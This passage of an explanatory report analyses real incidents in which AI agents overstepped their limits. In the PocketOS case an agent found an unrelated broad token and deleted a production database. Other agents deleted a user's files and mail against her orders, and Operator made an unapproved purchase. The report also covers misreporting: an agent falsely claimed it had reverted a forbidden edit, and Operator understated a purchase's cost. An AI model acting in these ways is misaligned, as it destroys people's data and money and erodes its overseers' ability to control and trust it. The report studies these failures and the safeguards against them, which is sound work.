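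Even without compaction, a perfect record on the test mailbox would have been limited evidence. If the agent had handled that mailbox correctly 30 times out of 30, a standard statistical rule of thumb would still allow a failure rate of up to about 10 percent on similar mailboxes. The result would set no upper limit on the failure rate for a mailbox many times larger, with different mail in it.

A copy of the real inbox would have been a better test, because it would have filled the context window without putting the originals at risk. Yue could also have used OpenClaw's `/compact` command to force compaction during the toy inbox test, then checked whether the agent still waited for approval. Passing this second test would have been only mildly reassuring, since a summary of a short conversation has more room for a rule than a summary of thousands of e-mails.

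### What OpenClaw changed

OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.2.24 early on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The release notes list new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and equivalents in other languages. The program also began to accept stop phrases that end in punctuation, such as "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The code change adds "stop don't do anything" as well, so the new list covers all three of Yue's orders. The release notes do not mention her, but the wording and the timing make it very likely that her case prompted the change.

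According to OpenClaw's later help page, the new phrases still work only if they make up the whole message, so "Stop deleting my e-mails" would probably still reach the model as ordinary conversation.

OpenClaw later changed how it handles ordinary messages too. By May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, it delivered them during a run by default, after the current tool calls had finished and before the model chose its next action. This would have helped Yue if the agent was issuing a separate command for each batch of mail. But one of its commands carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop ran inside a single command, her message would have reached the model only after the loop had finished. According to a later version of the same manual page, delivering a message this way still does not abort tools that are already running. Users can choose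 a setting called `interrupt` to make any new message end the current run.

The changes to compaction were more gradual, and none of them mentions Yue. One, OpenClaw's *Compaction/Safeguard*, made the program keep recent messages word for word, which does little to preserve a rule given at the start of a long task. In March, OpenClaw's *build* (2026) added a setting that lets users choose which sections of a standing instructions file the program puts back into the context window after compaction.

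OpenClaw now also copies the user's active request from one summary to the next, according to its manual page on compaction. Yue's instruction to wait was part of her request, so this copy would probably have preserved it. A rule from an earlier conversation, such as never to touch mail from a bank, might not be part of the active request, so whether it was kept would depend more on the summary. The program also reserves part of the summarizer's input for the user's older messages and checks the summary for pending requests.

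These measures can still fail. If no summary passes the checks after the permitted retries, the program uses the best summary available so that the session can continue. OpenClaw's manual describes this fallback as "deliberately lossy", meaning that older details and pending requests may leave the model's context. The user now gets a visible warning when this happens, but the agent can keep working before anyone reads it.

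Yue's agent itself added a hard rule to its memory file that it must show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. It also promised that the deletions would not happen again. According to Tom's Hardware, text in that file survives compaction. The rule is therefore less likely to disappear, but the model can still fail to follow it, unlike a control outside the model's context.

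## PocketOS, April 2026: a live database deleted during a staging task

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database with a single command. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Yue could stop her agent partway through her mailbox, but this deletion was complete by the time PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, noticed it. He posted a long account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

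PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran it on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane stressed that this was the most capable model on sale, to head off the objection that he should have bought a better one. However, Chandler (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the model had been Anthropic's flagship only until mid-April. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

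### From a staging task to a deleted volume

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in staging. It ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means that a password or key isn't the one the system expects. Crane does not say what the task was or which credential failed. According to him, the agent then did the following:

1. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
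2. It looked for a credential that would let it do this and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task.
3. It sent a request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company's servers orders. The request contained the token, the order `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID.
4. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The volume's backups went with it.

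Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway has confirmed the last two steps. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and writes that the server honored it and that the volume was a production volume. Railway could check this, and the admission reflected badly on its product, so this part of the case is better supported than almost anything in Yue's case. The evidence for the earlier steps comes from Crane and from what the agent told him afterwards. Landymore warns in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database* that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

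The agent probably had no information identifying the volume as production. In its reply to Crane, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the volume's ID was "shared across environments". Like the other agents' confessions, this is weak evidence, but the command gives its account some independent support, because it contains an ID, a string of letters and digits, but no name or environment.

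Nobody has explained why that ID led to the production data. Staging and production may have used the same volume, or one ID may have covered both environments' storage, as the agent's phrase suggests. The agent may also have picked up the wrong ID. Railway advertises its environments as a way to prevent actions in one from affecting another, so the answer would matter to its other customers too. A log of the session would show where the agent got the ID and what it had read about the volume, but none appears to be public.

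### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line program. He writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that PocketOS would never have stored it if he had known.

When a program sends a token, the server looks up whose account it belongs to and what it permits, but has no information about why someone created it. Crane meant to use his token for managing domains, but according to Abdelwahab it was an account token, the broadest kind. Railway's manual explains that a program with such a token can do anything the token's owner may do, across all the owner's projects (Railway's *Public API* lists the three kinds of token that a customer can create). Crane had the right to delete the production volume, so any program holding his token could delete it too.

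He went further and claimed that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, with no way to restrict one by operation, environment or resource. That is too strong, because two narrower kinds existed:

| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can reach | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace | One workspace, with all its projects | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
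| Project, for staging | The staging environment of one project | Probably not, unless staging and production shared the volume |
| Project, for production | The production environment of one project | Probably, since Railway lists no limit by type of operation |

Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token screen did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. He also writes that "the right scope existed", which is doubtful for this job. PocketOS presumably managed domains for its live service, so it would have needed a token with access to production, and none of Railway's three kinds of token was limited to domains. A project token for production, left in the same file, would have protected PocketOS's other projects but probably not its database.

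Customers had raised the subject of token access long before. One, posting on Railway's forum as pascal, asked whether using the API always required a key to all of a user's projects. Railway now tells developers in its authentication guide to "choose the narrowest token that does the job". Developers can follow this advice, an application of the principle of least privilege, only as far as Railway offers tokens that are narrow enough.

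The agent was not supposed to have this token. It found and used a stronger credential than the one it was given for the task.

### Why the backups went with the data

Railway lets customers schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups of a volume. The caveats at the end of the *Backups* page in Railway's manual include the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane took this to mean that Railway stored the backups inside the volume. Abdelwahab instead describes a cascading delete, in which the API call made the server delete the volume and everything recorded as belonging to it. Either way, Crane had no recent backup to restore that Friday.

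Backups of this kind let a customer restore Monday's data if an agent empties the reservations table on Tuesday, but if the agent deletes the whole volume, the backups are deleted too. Protecting against that requires a copy that doesn't depend on the volume, such as a logical dump, a file of the database's contents that the customer can keep with another company. Railway now states in its guide to the Postgres database that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data, "not against deleting the volume itself", and recommends logical dumps to protect against deletion.

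At least one Railway customer had seen the danger. In the forum post *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny wrote that he often wiped test volumes and feared accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too. Another user replied that there seemed to be no way to prevent it.

The newest copy that Crane could restore himself was three months old. If PocketOS had saved a nightly database dump outside Railway, he could have restored everything except that day's bookings within hours. Crane fairly describes the sentence about wiping as "buried" in Railway's documentation, but that does not explain why PocketOS had made no separate copy since January.

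### The rules in force and who wrote them

The agent was subject to two sets of written rules, the system prompt Cursor supplies with its product and the project rules PocketOS had added for its own code. Crane published neither in full. The published wording comes from the agent's reply, and Crane confirms only that it is consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and his company's rules.

The agent attributed one rule to its "system rules", and Crane treats it as Cursor's: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git is a program that records the versions of a project's code, and the rule gives the example of a forced push, which can overwrite the shared record. Deleting a disk through Railway's API is not a git command, so the rule as worded did not cover what the agent did. In its reply, the agent argued that the rule still applied because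 the deletion was "far worse than a force push", and a careful employee would no doubt have concluded the same before deleting anything. But later accounts tend to leave out the word "git". Crane shortens the rule to "don't run destructive operations", and Chandler describes a ban on all destructive or irreversible commands.

The other rule the agent quoted was "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" Crane doesn't say who wrote it, but the capitals and swearing suggest it was probably PocketOS rather than Cursor. If the agent assumed that the volume belonged to staging, it broke this rule. But the rule is a poor standard for judging the agent, because agents make assumptions at nearly every step and the rule doesn't identify any specific action as forbidden.

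The agent also listed other failings, including acting without being asked and not reading Railway's documentation, and wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as an admission that the agent broke all its safety rules. The list reads more like a description of what went wrong, and no published document shows that each item was a rule.

The deletion was plainly overreach, and it probably violated the instruction not to guess, but no rule quoted in the PocketOS case mentions volumes, databases or Railway. Lemkin had forbidden changes and Yue had forbidden action without her approval, and their agents disobeyed. PocketOS is therefore the weakest of the three cases as an example of an agent breaking its instructions, though it did the most harm to other people.

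The agent may also have been limited by Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as a mode in which an agent can only read until the user approves a plan. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, wrote that Crane had said on X that the agent was in this mode. document8n repeats the claim on Railway's forum in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*. If it is true, the agent broke one of the product's standing limits, and the case for a violation is much stronger. But the claim is hearsay, and Crane's long account mentions Plan Mode only to criticize Cursor's record, without saying that this session used it.

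### Ten minutes to notice, two days to recover

Crane does not say how he discovered the deletion, but within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evals, or automated tests, for it. His reply suggests that even he did not know how Railway's API handled deletions.

The deletion was discovered in under ten minutes, which is quick compared with the other cases, but still too late. Lemkin could reverse his loss for days because Replit kept earlier versions of his database, and Yue could save the mail her agent had not yet reached. Crane's agent finished the deletion with one request, and after that he had no way to undo it. Even if he had been watching the screen, intervening after ten seconds would have been too late, because the deletion took nine.

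On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. He got the software running again by restoring the three-month-old backup, but reservations and sign-ups made since then were missing. Stripe, the payment company, was still billing some customers who had no account in the restored database.

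News reports, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, describe an outage of 30 hours or more. Crane's "30+ hours" is how long he had waited without learning whether Railway could recover the data. His customers were working from the old backup by then, so the software may have been down for less time.

Railway did have the data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups, in case of fire or hardware failure. Railway used these to restore the database, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all its data back. The restoration took two days, according to Computing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message dated 27 April in which Crane says Cooper had told him of the recovery.

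The wait was partly due to a misunderstanding at Railway. Sarah Bedell, who works in marketing there, told Chandler that a support engineer had thought someone else was already working on the ticket. Crane had suspected that Railway had no way to recover the data, but he was wrong. Railway had a backup, but its customer couldn't see it and its staff took more than a day to mention it, so it didn't help the people at the rental counters on Saturday.

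### Railway's 48-hour delay and the gap in it

Until August 2025, deleting a volume on Railway was final. In *Changelog #0252* (2025), Railway announced a soft delete that would keep a deleted volume recoverable for 48 hours and let the customer restore it with one click. If that had applied to Crane's volume, his ten minutes would have been well within the recovery period.

The delay did not apply, because Railway had added it only to deletions made in its dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. The API's `volumeDelete` call still destroyed the volume immediately. For eight months, then, deleting a volume from the same account had different results depending on whether a person used the dashboard or a program used the API. After the incident, a customer named sungkhum asked on Railway's forum whether the company would change this, in a thread titled *Any changes to protect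 database backups from volume delete?* The reply, evidently from Railway's staff, confirmed that dashboard deletions had long had the grace period and that the API call used by the agent had not.

Bedell and Abdelwahab both call the API route "legacy", which suggests it was little used. However, Abdelwahab also writes that automated deployment scripts had always relied on it to carry out commands as soon as they arrived. Script authors could reasonably want this, but it left the faster and less closely watched route without the safeguard.

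Railway extended the delay to the API within days of the deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, states that the company made the change after an agent used a token from a developer's machine to delete a production database. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. If an agent ran the same command now, the customer would have two days to restore the volume, although the live service would probably still fail until someone restored it.

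The change does not cover every way of losing a volume's contents. On 7 May a customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), accidentally replaced a production volume and asked for help on the forum in *Production Data Loss*. The reply explained that customers who delete a volume have 48 hours to restore it and get a link by e-mail, but that this does not cover volumes that have been wiped. The e-mail also alerts the customer to the deletion, so someone who hasn't been watching the agent could find out while the data still exists.

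### The dispute over responsibility

Crane blamed Railway most. He considered its failures worse than Cursor's because they were built into the platform and affected every customer with production data there. He then blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that had not stopped the agent, and left the model's share of the blame for a later article. He found little fault with PocketOS.

Many readers found fault with Crane. Some of them wrote in *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a Hacker News thread he had started under the username jeremyccrane. They objected that he had issued a token without checking its powers, left it where an agent could read it and kept no proper backups. One called his account a post-mortem written to shift all the blame to others. Crane answered that his company had followed Cursor's rules, thought it had protected its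 keys and trusted the backups of a widely used host. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that when critics on X told him he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it."

Bedell said a "rogue customer AI" had been granted a token with full permissions. She and Crane were describing the same file. Crane never meant the agent to use the token, but an agent in a code editor reads files as part of its work and can use whatever it can read. The critics are right that this was PocketOS's responsibility, but they are less convincing when they treat it as the whole explanation. If Railway had extended its 48-hour delay to the API before the incident instead of just after it, Crane would have lost only a few minutes to a leaked token.

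Crane also complained that the API required no confirmation, and commenters in the thread disagreed on this point. Several programmers pointed out that when one program calls another, no person is there to confirm, so an agent that can send a deletion request can also confirm it. Crane's post had partly answered this objection by calling for approval that an agent could not complete by itself, for example by text message or email. That would work as long as the agent had no access to the phone or the mailbox. Railway's fix avoids the problem by accepting the deletion request but keeping the data.

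Cursor's part is harder to judge. Crane quotes its documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering production, but he does not say whether he had them switched on or whether Cursor showed an approval prompt before the agent sent its request. He does cite a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent ran further commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". He says a member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. If he is right about that, Cursor had known for months that its restrictions could fail.

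Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have given its side. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company after the recovery, and Live Science had not received Anthropic's reply when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*. David Gerard, who writes the critical newsletter Pivot to AI, told Chandler that guardrails on chatbots are either filters on the output or extra instructions "pleading with the bot". That description fits the rules that PocketOS and Cursor had written, but not a 48-hour delay on Railway's servers, which applies regardless of what text the model produces.

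Crane's view of Railway softened once he had his data back. When he announced the recovery, he wrote that he had always loved the service and wanted to help improve it. He had made his harshest charges on the Saturday when he believed he had lost three months of his customers' records. One was about Railway's MCP server, a connection for AI tools that the company had promoted the day before and that played no part in the deletion. Abdelwahab recommends the server as the safer route because it uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and he writes that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" there. A fixed set of tools cannot guarantee this, since an agent can still point a permitted tool at the wrong project.

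## Claude Code, September 2026: 48,000 files deleted outside the test copy

In the PocketOS case, the agent apparently deleted production data because it mistook the volume for part of staging. In September 2026 a developer reported a similar mix-up over file locations on his Windows computer. He had told an agent running in Claude Code to work on a copy of his project and leave the originals alone. The agent wrote a script to delete an old copy, and in 103 seconds the script also deleted 48,218 files that he identified as his live project.

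### The eleventh task

The developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, needed repairs to a set of programs he used to analyze historical data on stock options. According to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив*, he told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its changes on the copies, and not touch the originals. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, quotes the instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The Ukrainian reports only paraphrase it, so the exact wording is uncertain, but all of them describe the same limit.

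The agent had completed ten of its 11 tasks. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project's files for trying out fixes. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would delete the old mirror first. Deleting it was reasonable, since its files were due to be removed anyway, but the mirror contained 614 directory junctions, and through them the script reached the live project. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong.

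The agent reported the damage itself, but only after the script had finished. It told Craig to stop and read its message, then wrote "I broke something". The script had deleted about 540 files a second, so even if Craig had stopped it after ten seconds, about 5,400 files would already have been gone.

Craig therefore learned of the loss from the agent rather than by noticing missing files, which is unusual among these cases. The warning was also of some use, because continued use of a disk can overwrite deleted files that recovery software might still find. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that Reddit users suggested such software and shadow copies, the earlier versions of files that Windows sometimes keeps. It is unclear whether Craig recovered anything.

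### How a junction leads out of the copy

A directory junction in Windows looks like an ordinary folder, but a program that opens it gets the contents of another folder. Developers can use junctions to keep a test copy small, copying only the files that will change and linking to the rest. Craig's mirror probably worked this way, since it held 7,332 files of its own and linked to tens of thousands of others.

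Suppose the live project is in `C:\options` and the test copy is in `C:\mirror`. The copy has a real folder called `code`, and it has a junction called `prices` that leads to `C:\options\prices`. A script then deletes every file it can find under `C:\mirror`:

| Path that the script deletes | Where the file really is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `C:\mirror\code\report.py` | `C:\mirror\code\report.py` | The old copy is gone, as intended |
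| `C:\mirror\prices\2024.csv` | `C:\options\prices\2024.csv` | The original is gone |

The junction gave a single file, `2024.csv`, two addresses. Both listed paths begin with `C:\mirror`, so anyone who read the list without knowing about the junction would probably think the deletion was confined to the copy.

A script can delete such a mirror safely by removing the junction itself without following it. This breaks the link and leaves `C:\options\prices` unchanged. According to Craig's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place, followed them and deleted the files they pointed to.

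The script also deleted the stored file contents from the project's `.git` folder, where Git keeps the recorded versions of the files. Git's index, roughly a list of file names, survived, so Git could still list thousands of files but had nothing to restore them from. Craig admitted he had no current copy of the project in a remote repository, such as on GitHub. His version history, like PocketOS's backups on Railway, was stored in the same place as the data it was supposed to protect.

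yurukusa, who publishes a safety add-on for Claude Code, lists an earlier bug report of the same problem. In that report, a project's subfolder was a junction to the user's home directory, which holds their documents, settings and projects. The agent followed the junction and deleted the whole directory.

### What Craig's account establishes

Craig described the incident in a Reddit post that drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. The post is no longer up, and InternetUA suggests this is because it included a photograph of a screen. The press coverage adds little, because 24 Канал, InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* all relied on TechRadar, where *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the Reddit post. A separate TechRadar article published two days earlier, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*,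 put "allegedly" in its headline, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

The best evidence in the account is the script's log, which recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and Craig took the remaining 48,218 to be live files. The two figures add up to the total, but that doesn't confirm the second if Craig got it by subtraction, as Antipov's wording suggests. The log can show that the script deleted many files, but checking what Craig told the agent would require the session record, which does not appear to be public.

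Craig's account is still credible. Anyone with a Windows computer can reproduce the mechanism in a scratch folder, and it explains how a script aimed at a copy could destroy the originals. Craig also had to admit that he kept no remote copy, and many Reddit users criticized him for it. The exact number of files and the exact wording of his instruction are less certain.

Anthropic does not seem to have commented on the case or announced a change because of it. Its manual describes a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts which files the agent's commands can reach. Antipov notes that the built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. A developer working directly in Windows, as Craig may have been, would have needed another way to confine the agent.

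### Breaking a rule through a false belief

An agent can break a rule knowingly or because it has a false belief about where it is working. "Belief" here means only the location that the agent's plans and commands assume, which a good log would show. In the example above, the rule is to leave `C:\options` alone. The agent breaks this rule knowingly if it writes that it will empty `C:\options` because the tests need a clean start. It acts on a false belief if it sets out to empty `C:\mirror` and reaches `C:\options` through a junction.

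Craig's agent almost certainly acted on a false belief. It aimed its script at the mirror, and deleting the live files defeated the task because the agent needed the originals to build the new mirror.

The agent's exact false belief is harder to determine. 24 Канал and SC Media UK write that the agent did not recognize the junctions as links. But the script left the junctions themselves in place. It may have deleted only files and ignored all folders, including junctions. Or the agent may have known about the junctions and set the script to keep them, without realizing that the script would still follow them. In that case the agent knew of the danger and handled it badly, which is closer to carelessness than to ignorance. The script's code would show which explanation is correct.

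Either way, the agent violated its instructions, because Craig had set an explicit limit to protect the original files. His loss depended on which files the script reached, so it was the same as if the agent had emptied his project on purpose.

The difference matters for prevention, however. Writing the rule in capital letters, or repeating it before every task, might help against an agent that gives the rule too little weight. It would have done little for Craig, whose agent could have agreed with the rule and still run the same script. If he had asked beforehand whether the agent was working only in the copy, it would probably have said yes. The agent didn't know where the files were actually stored on the disk, but a program can work out each file's real location before deleting it.

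### A home directory deleted by a safety test

A month earlier, in August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB while Claude was testing a safeguard against this kind of accident. The agents he used left a lot of junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked the model Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clean up when the agent was done, without deleting files still in use.

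Guillemot found the first version too complicated. Claude Fable then started a safety review on its own initiative, in which a fresh copy of the model checked the code. Because the script deleted files permanently, Anthropic's software classed the work as risky and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 5, and then to the even older Opus 4.8. WinFuture's *KI-Bot läuft Amok, löscht gesamtes 700-GB-System statt Temp-Ordner* (2026), which draws on Guillemot's posts on X, reports that Opus 4.8 correctly worked out that the script must never delete the home directory and wrote a test for this, but the test used one variable name for two things.

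A variable is a name that stands for a value, and a program can change the value as it runs. The collision probably went something like this, with invented names:

| Step | What `target` stands for |
|---|---|
| The test creates a scratch folder | `/tmp/test-1` |
| The test puts in the home directory, to see whether the safeguard refuses to delete it | `/home/sam` |
| The safeguard refuses, so the test passes | `/home/sam` |
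| The test cleans up after itself by deleting `target` | `/home/sam` |

The last step should have deleted the scratch folder, but `target` had changed, so it deleted the home directory and left the junk in `/tmp` untouched. It presumably used an ordinary delete command that did not go through the safeguard. A second variable name would have prevented the loss.

Guillemot had asked for a script that deleted temporary files safely. No published account mentions an order to stay out of the home directory, so the deletion went beyond his request without breaking a stated rule. Like Craig's loss, it came from a mistake about location, in this case about which folder a name referred to. It is unclear how or how quickly he noticed. He had no daily backup and at first lost a week's work, but he rebuilt most of it from GitHub and other places. WinFuture's headline overstates the damage by saying Claude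 deleted the entire system, while the article itself describes the home directory.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, which is plausible. A weaker model may be a sensible precaution against users misusing a strong one, but it is more likely to make a programming error, which was the danger here. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving both models the same task many times. Anthropic has apparently not commented on this either.

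Newer models have made similar mistakes, so the switch is not needed to explain this one. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware, the same month) reports that Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for its own temporary backup, deleted it, and included "Sorry, typo" in its reply.

OpenAI found the same problem in Codex, its rival to Claude Code. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in July, Thibault Sottiaux wrote that the company had investigated a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model then tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the home directory, to a temporary folder, but deleted the real home directory in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". This could happen if, for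 example, the change applied to only one command and had lapsed by the time the delete command ran. A careful programmer might also have pointed `$HOME` at a dummy folder in Guillemot's test, so even that precaution can go wrong.

An older case needed no variable of the agent's own. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* describes a bug report from November 2025 in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to delete it. In a command line, `~` is shorthand for the home directory, and without quotation marks around it the delete command went there. (Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has an interest in such stories, but the mechanism is well known.)

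### Baude's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude on 4 November 2026 to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Cross reports that Claude deleted Baude's current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law while he was at lunch, and that he discovered this only when he returned.

No report mentions a rule against deleting files, so the deletion was overreach rather than an instruction violation. Few people would think to add such a rule to a request about page numbers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, did violate an instruction early in 2026, when Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked it to organize his wife's desktop. According to Docker, he gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos.

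Nobody has explained why Claude deleted Baude's files. Baude has not said which model he used or how it got access to his computer, so it is impossible to tell whether it confused one folder with another, as in Craig's case, or made a different mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent's apology, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness", which could describe almost any accidental deletion. There is no sign that Anthropic has made a statement or changed the product.

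Baude kept the files in Dropbox and recovered them from its version history, which stores earlier versions and deleted files for a time, normally at least 30 days. A synced copy on another computer would probably have disappeared too, because Dropbox copies deletions along with other changes. Cross writes that the version history was well outside anything Claude could touch. That is probably right if the agent worked only with files on the computer. If it had also been able to log in to Baude's Dropbox account, it might have been able to delete the history too.

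## Violations that deleted nothing: a purchase, a code change and published screenshots

Baude came back from lunch and noticed that his files were gone. Most of the failures that developers report leave no missing files to notice. Al Hasan and Biswas found data loss in 170 of their 547 confirmed reports. In the other 377, the agent did other harm, such as degrading a system or causing a security breach.

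An agent can also break a rule without deleting anything, and its user can learn of it just as late. Since no data is missing, the user has to notice some other sign, such as a card payment or a crash.

### A price search that ended in a purchase

In February 2025, five months before the Replit deletion, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses its own web browser. He described the result in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered".

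To compare prices, Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services. He supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs there to check the final price, but Operator switched to Instacart. He walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip, a priority charge and several fees brought the total to $31.43.

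Judged by Fowler's instructions alone, the purchase was overreach rather than a violation, because he had not forbidden it. He came closest to permitting it when he mentioned adding eggs, but he was talking about filling a basket on another site to see a price. However, under OpenAI's standing rule for the product, Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase. It did not ask, so the case was an instruction violation.

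The evidence for this is unusually good because OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI added that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" implies that this had happened before. The statement also suggests that the model had to choose to ask for confirmation, since a program that held every payment until the user clicked would never skip that step. OpenAI does not appear to have published the cause. The AI Incident Database lists the purchase as Incident 1028, but the column is the only report it cites.

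Fowler found out about the purchase within a few minutes at most, and perhaps within seconds, because card apps usually send an alert as soon as a payment goes through. Operator did report the purchase in its own window afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. If Fowler had relied on that report, he would have underestimated the cost of the eggs by $11.75. Without the report or the alert, he might not have found out until the eggs arrived.

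OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements. AARP, an American organization for older people, later reported that ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase". OpenAI had made much the same promise about Operator, so the wording alone is little reassurance that agent mode will ask.

When Operator came out, Willison recommended letting it reach the checkout before giving it payment details. Fowler could have followed this advice only by first removing the saved cards from his accounts, because the login Operator needed to see the prices also allowed it to pay.

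### A code change against an "only add" rule

A developer normally gets no alert when an agent edits a file it was told to leave alone, whereas card companies notify customers of payments within seconds. In the "only add" case from Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, dated 30 September 2025, the developer told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code."

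The project ran on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's machines. The agent modified `wrangler.toml`, the project's settings file for that service, and the system failed to start. The agent also added a library for Amazon's S3 storage service. The new code then stopped with the error "DOMParser is not defined". Web browsers provide DOMParser, a tool for reading structured documents, but Cloudflare's environment does not. The live service went down, and the developer had to restore an earlier version in a hurry.

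The developer had allowed additions, so only the change to `wrangler.toml` broke the rule. The new code needed DOMParser and would have crashed even if the agent had left that file alone.

The agent's edit to the settings file stopped the system from starting, and the developer presumably gave the rule to prevent that. The edit therefore seems to be a violation, even if a settings file isn't strictly code. The agent may only have added lines to the file, since the developer's report, as Al Hasan and Biswas quote it, does not show the edit, but the same reasoning would apply.

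When the developer pointed out the change, the agent replied that it had reverted it and that `git diff`, a command that lists changes to files, showed none. The change was still there. The agent may have misreported the output, but `git diff` can also print nothing in this situation. By default, it compares the files with the latest version that Git has recorded or is about to record, which may not be the version from before the task. Suppose a settings file contained the line `main = "a.js"` on Monday, and the agent changes it to `main = "b.js"` and records the new version. `git diff` now prints nothing, and the developer would have to compare the file with Monday's version to see the edit. According to the report, the agent had already sent its code to the shared repository without letting the developer check it, so this may be what happened.

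The failed start probably revealed the violation, and the crash revealed the unsuitable library. The report doesn't say when either happened, so we don't know how long the problems went unnoticed. The developer reported losing "multiple hours", but that includes the repairs. The agent also falsely claimed to have reverted the file, which caused a second delay, because the developer already knew about the violation but still had to discover that the agent had not undone the damage.

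This is a single user's account, which Al Hasan and Biswas use to illustrate why their study was needed. They started with 16,586 issue reports from the public pages of 13 code models and tools. They used a vote among three language models to pick out the reports that described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547. The researchers also screened 68,816 academic papers and kept 185 to help build their categories, which came to 33 types of risk.

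The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical severity. More than 65 percent of the failures occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration, so the "only add" case came from a common kind of work. Before dividing up the reports, the two additional readers labeled trial sets of 30 and 39, and their labels matched the lead researcher's almost perfectly (0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). This is good evidence that the team classified the reports consistently, but it doesn't show that the users described events correctly, and many reports leave out the user's exact prompt.

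### Screenshots in public repositories

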